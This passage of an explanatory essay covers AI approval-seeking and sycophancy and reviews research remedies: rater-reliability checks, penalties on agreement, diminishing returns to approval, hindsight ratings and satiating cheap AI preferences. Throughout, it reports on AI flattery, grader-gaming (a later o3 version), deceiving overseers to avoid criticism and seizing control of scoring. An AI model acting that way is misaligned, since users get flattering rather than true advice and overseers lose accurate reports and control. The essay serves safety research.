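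The optimist then argues that an extremely weak Sympathy Reward does nothing and an extremely strong one overrides everything else, so some strength in between should matter without taking over. This doesn't follow if behaviour changes suddenly. In the earlier café example, the assistant did all the useful work until persuasion became slightly more profitable, and then did none. An agent's pride could lose its influence just as abruptly. Byrnes grants that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting. He no longer thinks the problem is unsolvable in principle, but he still considers it a way the plan could fail.

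### What corrects an imagined admirer?

After reading about Alex and Hugh, Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, asked Byrnes a more basic question: if imagined approval differs from what is actually good, what corrects it? The real Hugh can tell Alex that he has misunderstood him, but someone who imagines a cartoon character's approval gets no such correction. Wei Dai also doubted that imagined approval is a common motive in the fields he cares about most, philosophy and long-term strategy, where he thinks people mainly want the approval of living colleagues.

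Suppose an AI assistant advising a café owner takes pride in blunt warnings because it imagines a stern old accountant approving of each one. It warns her that her plan leaves out wages. She adds them, but the assistant keeps warning her about them in every conversation. Her irritation doesn't lessen its pride, since the imagined accountant still approves. This independence from her reactions keeps the assistant from flattering her, but it also prevents it from learning from her.

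People can also deliberately change whose admiration they imagine. One reader of *6 reasons* described replacing the person whose approval they had imagined with a fictional character they chose. The reader had been "pathologically selfless", and afterwards felt proud of selfish acts and was barely affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is a single anonymous account, but an AI that could edit itself would find such a replacement much easier.

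Byrnes replied to Wei Dai that he was studying what brains can do, and that a rare motive is still worth understanding. He said some people act on their self-image even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. His reply answers the doubt about how common the motive is, but not the question about correction.

He comes closer to it in his July notes, where he describes what he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If people keep correcting an agent's sense of what is good, some of their corrections will eventually be wrong, and the agent will learn the errors. If they stop, its old lessons will gradually lose their meaning as the world and its own ideas change. Byrnes leans towards continued correction, as happens with humans, but is not comfortable with either choice. Continued correction would mean that the café assistant listens to the owner's complaints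 about its warnings, including those she makes only because she doesn't want to hear about the wages.

### What would it take to build one?

Byrnes wrote that the Alex and Hugh post contained no plan for making AI safe and that he didn't have one. The July notes come closer, but he describes them as far short of a worked-out plan with tests for each assumption.

He is thinking of a future "brain-like" AI that learns by reinforcement in roughly the way he believes people do. Its designers would first have to find the concepts in its learned model that stand for human emotions. They could let the AI watch people on YouTube, then look for those concepts in its network and label them. They would also have to make sure that the AI uses the concepts when it thinks about the people around it, and then connect these thoughts to the reward. Films alone could teach it sympathy, but for Approval Reward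 it would have to meet people who react to the AI itself, for example by thanking it when it solves a problem.

Byrnes says that nobody has a full account of human emotions to use in giving an AI similar drives. An AI would also grow up without a human body, at a different speed and outside human society, so the same drives could produce different behaviour than they do in people. He expects companies to leave Approval Reward out unless somebody gives them both a method and a reason to use it.

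### Do language models already have some of it?

Byrnes thinks that people have Approval Reward, and that language models show some of the behaviour it produces, such as politeness, helpfulness and respect for norms, because they learn from text people wrote. Some researchers see this as a reason for optimism. Others consider the behaviour fake, brittle or unstable, and expect it to break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes took no side in December 2025, because he did not expect language models to lead to AI with fully general human abilities.

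A model's good behaviour is fake if the model only imitates the words of someone who cares, brittle if it fails in unfamiliar situations, and unstable if further training removes it. The evidence is strongest for instability. In his article on scheming, Byrnes argues that models pick up good behaviour in pre-training and that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers gradually corrupts it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot behaved well at first but became harmful within a few rounds of training on users' ratings. The later version of o3 also followed its grader much more closely than the early version did.

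The results suggest that imitation gives a model no strong defence against later rewards. Alex's pride, as Byrnes describes it, gets a fresh reward every time he imagines Hugh. A language model may have learned to write as Alex would but have nothing that renews the habit. Neither result shows that the original good behaviour was fake. If an honest clerk joined a corrupt office and started taking bribes, we wouldn't conclude that he had only been pretending before.

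Smith's cases suggest looking at what a model does when it expects nobody to check. A model that wants only praise has no reason to fix a mistake in a payroll spreadsheet that nobody will open again, while one that wants to be praiseworthy does. Fixing it would still be weak evidence of pride, since the model might act from habit or because it suspects somebody is watching.

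## Which changes to the objective or the feedback reduce the risks?

Developers don't yet know how to give an agent a lasting wish to deserve praise. They can more easily change the score it learns from, or how they collect it. MONA, which trains each step separately, is one such change, and OpenAI promised others after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. Researchers have also proposed correcting for biased raters, limiting how much approval counts, asking for ratings later, and giving the agent what it wants.

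### Why more ratings don't remove a bias

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, split each rating into three parts:

rating = true value + bias + noise

Random noise averages out over many ratings, but bias does not, because it pushes in the same direction every time. A truthful rater has almost no bias. A sycophantic rater rewards the agent for whatever it was already inclined to do. An adversarial rater marks good behaviour down, and a lazy rater has the same effect by rewarding shortcuts.

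Suppose warning the café owner about the wages is worth 5 to her and praising her plan is worth 2. Four out of five raters enjoy praise and add 4 to its score. Praise then averages 5.2 and the warning 5, so an agent that learns from the average will praise the plan, and the owner loses 3 compared with a warning. Hiring ten times as many raters would only make the agent's estimate of 5.2 more precise.

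Ghasemi and Crowley prove that this loss continues at a constant rate. An agent that learns well soon chooses the highest-rated action almost every time. Over T rounds, the number of exceptions grows about as fast as √(T ln T), so they make up a shrinking share of its choices. If the highest-rated action is worth Δ less than the best one, the agent loses at least TΔ, minus a correction for those exceptions. In the example, the loss is about 3 per request for as long as the assistant runs, and it starts sooner if the assistant learns faster.

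Taking the median rating instead of the average helps if only a few raters are biased. If one rater in five added 20 to their rating of praise, the average would be 6 but the median would still be 2. With four biased raters in five, the median for praise is 6, so the agent still chooses praise.

Other methods estimate each rater's reliability from how well their ratings agree with everyone else's. Dawid and Skene published a classic version in 1979. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It estimates each rater's reliability from answers that several people rated and adjusts the training accordingly, which improved the models it tested. But when most raters share a bias, these methods will treat the raters who don't share it as unreliable.

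### Judging the judges

Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm, Epistemic Source Alignment, compares raters with a few checkable facts instead of with each other. The agent starts by trusting all raters equally. At random moments, about one step in ten, it looks up a fact that bears on what it just did and measures how far each rater's score was from it. It then multiplies its trust in that rater by

e^(−η × error)

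where η sets how harshly it punishes errors. It rescales the trust weights so that they add up to 1, and learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

In one test, the agent crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 20 while avoiding lava worth −50. A "candy" square was worth almost nothing, but 80% of the raters scored it at 10. The same raters scored the lava at −1. The agent could check the raters' scores only on the lava. With η at 0.5, one check there cuts its trust in each of these raters by a factor of about 44 billion, so the honest minority's scores immediately dominate. Agents that used the average or the median of the raters' scores went for the candy.

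In a second test, 80% of raters penalised a simulated one-legged robot for moving. With ordinary training the robot learned to stand still, but with the new method it learned to hop roughly as well as a robot trained on the true reward. Ghasemi and Crowley describe a simple check on whether the robot was making progress, but their table of settings lists the true reward itself as the signal for the checks. This makes the result less impressive, because an agent with access to the true reward has little need of raters.

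Ghasemi and Crowley also varied the share of biased raters in a task where the agent repeatedly chose among ten options. Dawid and Skene's method did very well when 20% of raters were biased, began to do worse at 40%, and failed once most were biased. The new method still worked at 80%, and lost only a little performance when every rater was honest. When every rater was biased, all the methods failed. They report that their agent then trusts no rater and chooses at random, but the algorithm rescales the raters' weights to add up to 1, so at least one rater always has a positive weight.

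Raters might learn to pass the checks. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a rater who wants to keep their influence can't have a bias of more than twice the check's typical error. The proof assumes that the check is right on average about everything the rater judges. In the grid, the raters were caught because they lied about the lava as well as the candy. A rater who lied only about the candy would have passed every check.

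A real rater could easily insist on correct arithmetic and still reward any assistant that calls their idea inspired. Checking such raters on wage bills would make the agent trust them more and give them more influence over how it judges ideas.

### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Ghasemi and Crowley wrote their facts by hand and consider this the main limitation of the method. Anyone can check whether the café plan includes wages, but whether the owner should risk her savings on it depends on how much she values security, which can't be looked up in a reference book.

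*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists choices that developers make when they train on human ratings (RLHF). Technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none. To check that ratings are valid, a developer can test whether raters agree with each other or with "gold label" answers that the designers wrote. On a disputed question, a gold label is just the designer's opinion, so an agent that relies on raters who match it learns to seek the designer's approval.

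Seemingly neutral rules about whose ratings to keep can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings and removed the people whose answers were highly inconsistent. This reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing inconsistent raters is an improvement if they have no real opinion, but they may also be the people who find the questions hard.

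Checking an AI's answers can also lead it to flatter users. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants its AI to look reliable and users who don't know how reliable it is. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, the AI can avoid scrutiny by staying close to what they already believe, so it becomes sycophantic even though nobody rewards it for agreeing. The café owner expects a profit, so she would check a forecast of a large loss but not one of a small profit.

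Checking every answer equally leads the AI to exaggerate. Suppose cafés like the user's break even on average, and the AI sees signs of a £10,000 loss. If it knows that such signs are only half reliable, its honest forecast is a £5,000 loss. An AI as reliable as the company advertises might forecast an £8,000 loss, so the AI says £8,000 to appear that reliable. In this model, no pattern of checking produces complete honesty. The AI's bias towards users' beliefs weakens as its real accuracy approaches the advertised level, so a company could reduce the bias by advertising lower accuracy.

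### Taking points off for agreement

A developer that knows which way raters are biased can correct the reward directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) identifies the smallest change to ordinary training that stops a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was at the start. The change is a penalty on responses that agree with a user's false belief. In the earlier example, where a 0.2-point advantage raised the rate of praise from 50% to 88%, a 0.2-point penalty would keep it at 50%.

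The right penalty on agreement depends on how hard the developer trains. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time. Its corrections all score 1, while 99% of its agreeable answers score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 10. Corrections score far higher on average, and gentle training lowers agreement slightly, to 48%. But if the developer cuts the penalty for departing from the starting model to a tenth of its size, agreement rises to 99%, because training now gives much more weight to the rare charming answers. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible, so a developer who measured only average scores could decide that no penalty on agreement was needed.

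The method keeps preference training from making a model more sycophantic, but it does not remove sycophancy that is already there. The models that Yang and colleagues tested usually took the user's side even before this training. The method also requires someone to recognise that the user's belief is false, which is much easier when the belief is about a wage bill than when it is about a quarrel.

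### Stopping approval from dominating

A designer can also make each extra unit of approval count for less. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, studied agents with one objective for performance and another for safety. Their most successful rule transforms the score x on each objective before adding the results:

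- ln(x + 1) if x is positive
- 1 − e^(−x) if x is zero or negative

Gains matter less and less as they grow, while losses matter more and more.

This rule does well in the earlier example of the persuasive assistant, which has 10 units of effort and can put up to 6 into useful work. The assistant no longer suddenly abandons useful work at some level of persuasive skill, p. It does all 6 units when p is 3 and about 5.1 when p is 10. However persuasive it becomes, it never does less than 4.5, because the first units of benefit to the user are worth much more than another unit of approval.

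As with the weighted sum, this works only if persuasion can't also inflate the measure of her benefit. Otherwise, limiting approval only gives the agent a reason to inflate that measure instead. Smith and colleagues argue that balancing several objectives protects against Goodhart's law when the measures are "somewhat uncorrelated", but persuasion can make approval and measured benefit rise together.

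A hard cap on approval wouldn't prevent manipulation either, because the assistant might still use persuasion to reach the cap with less effort.

The weight given to a loss depends heavily on the units used to measure it. A harm of 5 counts as −147, and about 10^64 units of approval would be needed to outweigh it. If the designer measures the same harm in units a hundred times larger, it counts as −0.05, and less than a tenth of a unit of approval outweighs it.

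Smith and colleagues' experiments show the same sensitivity. They compared their rule with an older one that first brings safety up to a set threshold and then maximises performance. The scores below combine safety and performance, averaged over the whole learning period.

| Task | Size of safety signal | New rule | Older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying bottles that break when dropped | Normal | 6.5 | 1.8 |
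| Carrying bottles that break when dropped | 100 times larger | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Moving a box without getting it stuck | Normal | −10.3 | 10.8 |
| Moving a box without getting it stuck | 10 times larger | 10.9 | 10.7 |

After training, the best new rule and the older one performed almost equally well. None of the tasks involved people or approval, so the results show how the calculations work but not whether they would make an agent flatter people less.

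An agent with many objectives may also do nothing, because every action makes at least one of them worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that it should then ask a person. An assistant trying not to displease the café owner, her husband and the bank would have to ask quite often.

### Hiding the goal from the agent

*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes an agent that can't inspect part of its own utility function. It can use the hidden part to score possible outcomes, but it forgets the scores, and it loses utility whenever it learns anything about what the hidden part rewards. Because corrections from people reveal something about its purpose, the agent tries to avoid them by working out what people want and doing it.

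A large penalty for criticism gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid it, which the agent could also do by hiding its mistakes. Garcia replies that a large enough penalty makes deception not worthwhile unless the agent is certain to succeed. But the penalty has to grow as the agent gets better at deceiving. If deception would gain 3 points and fails 1% of the time, the penalty must be above 300, and if it fails 0.1% of the time, above 3,000. Garcia also accepts that the agent might do best by changing what people want. There are no experiments, and it is unclear whether anyone could build a language model this way.

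### Asking after the consequences

An immediate rating depends on the outcome the user expects, and an assistant can raise that expectation without improving the outcome itself. *RLHS* removes the incentive to do so by showing evaluators an outcome before they give a rating. In its main test, a chatbot with access to the features of three products advises a shopper who can't see them. The shopper decides, a simulator shows whether the purchase met their needs, and the evaluator then rates the chatbot.

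The simulator uses the product's actual features, not the chatbot's claims about them. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television still won't have it. The simulator may be somewhat inaccurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence its errors.

Language models played the shoppers and evaluators during training. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the shopper's needs, and up to 1 if it met them at the lowest price. Buying nothing scored 0. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7b on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the average score fell to −0.71. When they trained it with simulated hindsight, the average score was 0.18, or 0.12 if a much smaller model did the simulating.

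The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of trained versions of another model, Llama-3-8b.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The ratings that most companies collect would barely have distinguished the two chatbots. But people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their hindsight ratings could not show whether a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A television's resolution is also easier to simulate than three years of running a café. *RLHS* notes that complicated situations with many stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

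Developers can also use people's later behaviour as feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. It suggests returned goods and cancelled bookings as further evidence, since people don't keep a bad product out of politeness. But behaviour is biased too, because people may keep a bad product when returning it is a nuisance.

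### How long should a developer wait?

*RLHS* includes a proof that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to the user's full utility. If each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, then ignoring everything after N steps changes the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × range / (1 − γ)

where the range is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With a γ of 0.9 and a range of 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.4 after 30.

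The proof assumes that the user's preferences are fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob hated his first conspiracy theory but loved the later ones, so delaying his feedback would replace an honest complaint with praise. An assistant that talks to the café owner every day for a year can also teach her to blame the weather for her losses. Waiting longer for feedback reveals more of the consequences, but it also gives the assistant more time to influence the person who will judge them.

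A simulation avoids part of this problem, because the assistant has no contact with the evaluator between the advice and the rating. When the outcomes are real, a developer could ask someone who hasn't been using the assistant to judge how things turned out. Farquhar and colleagues' warning still applies in both cases if the assistant can make an outcome look better than it is.

### Giving the agent what it wants

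If an agent cheats to get a high score, developers could give it the score anyway. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this to feeding people. Good people get hungry, and almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat. Some unintended AI preferences may also be easy to satisfy. If a model has a preference for top marks from a grader, a developer can arrange them after every task without changing the public version of the model. The model would lose the marks only if the developer caught it undermining human control.

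To decide how much to reward the model, the developer offers it a choice between a guaranteed reward and, for example, a 99% chance of whatever it most prefers among the things the developer can easily provide. The developer adjusts the guaranteed reward until the model is roughly indifferent between the two, then gives that reward for every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

Suppose a model usually gets 60% of the maximum score by working honestly. Seizing control of the scoring is then worthwhile if it has more than a 60% chance of success. If the developer promises the model 99% for honest work, that threshold rises to 99%. But if the model estimates only an 80% chance that the developer will keep the promise, the threshold falls to about 79%.

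Satisfying a model's desire for good marks may also make it more useful. A model that is sure of getting them has less reason to produce safety research that only looks good, and any desire it has to help has more influence. This matters most for work that people can't easily check. But the model might also put in less effort, which Redwood Research thinks developers could test for and perhaps correct with a little more training.

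A more serious objection is that the model may want other things as well. If 90% of its unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the wish for high scores leaves it free to pursue power. Redwood Research accepts that this could be a decisive reason not to use the method, and also expects the method to stop working once AI systems are vastly more powerful than people.

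Finding out a model's preferences is also difficult. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts it chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it refused to choose. It may have been telling the truth, or it may have expected people to disapprove of such preferences.

The method suits a model that wants a high score better than one that wants people's approval. The late version of o3 followed its grader against its users' wishes, and a developer controls the grader but not the café owner's opinion. Redwood Research considers wants that depend on distant events hard to satisfy, because developers can't control those events. A developer could fake a message from a delighted owner, but the model would then have good reason to doubt the developer's next promise.

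### What each remedy depends on

Each of these changes helps only while something the agent can't influence stays accurate.

| Change | Biased raters | Manipulation | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting raters who pass checks | Helps if their bias shows up in checkable facts | Helps if the agent can't reach the source of the facts | Some honest raters |
| Penalising agreement | Corrects a bias that the developer can measure | Reduces flattery but not other methods | Knowing when the user is wrong |
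| Diminishing returns to approval | Reduces the effect of inflated approval | Helps while another measure stays honest | Sensible units |
| Hiding the goal | Little help | Helps only if deception is risky | A very large penalty |
| Rating after the outcome | Helps if the outcome reveals the mistake | Removes the reward for false hopes | An outcome and an evaluator the agent can't control |
| Satisfying cheap wants | No help | Weakens one motive for it | Trust, and no stronger hidden motive |

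The first three changes mainly address mistakes in the ratings, and would be useful even if no agent tried to manipulate anyone. Hindsight ratings address both mistakes and manipulation, as long as the agent can't disguise the outcome. Satisfying the agent's wants doesn't help a café owner whose assistant flatters her out of habit.

None of these changes is safe with an agent that can already outwit everyone involved. Such an agent could supply false facts for the checks, arrange convincing outcomes, or take control because it is nearly certain to succeed. Cheap satisfaction partly addresses this by giving an agent that could fool its raters less reason to do so, but it fails if the agent is confident enough of success or wants something developers can't provide.

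Some of the changes could supply what others lack. Ghasemi and Crowley's method needs facts, which later outcomes provide. A developer could follow a sample of cafés for a year, see which ones ran out of money, and lower its trust in raters who had given five stars to the advice those cafés followed. This would identify raters who overpraise ideas as well as those who get the arithmetic wrong. The sample would have to be large because good plans sometimes fail, and somebody other than the assistant would have to keep the accounts.
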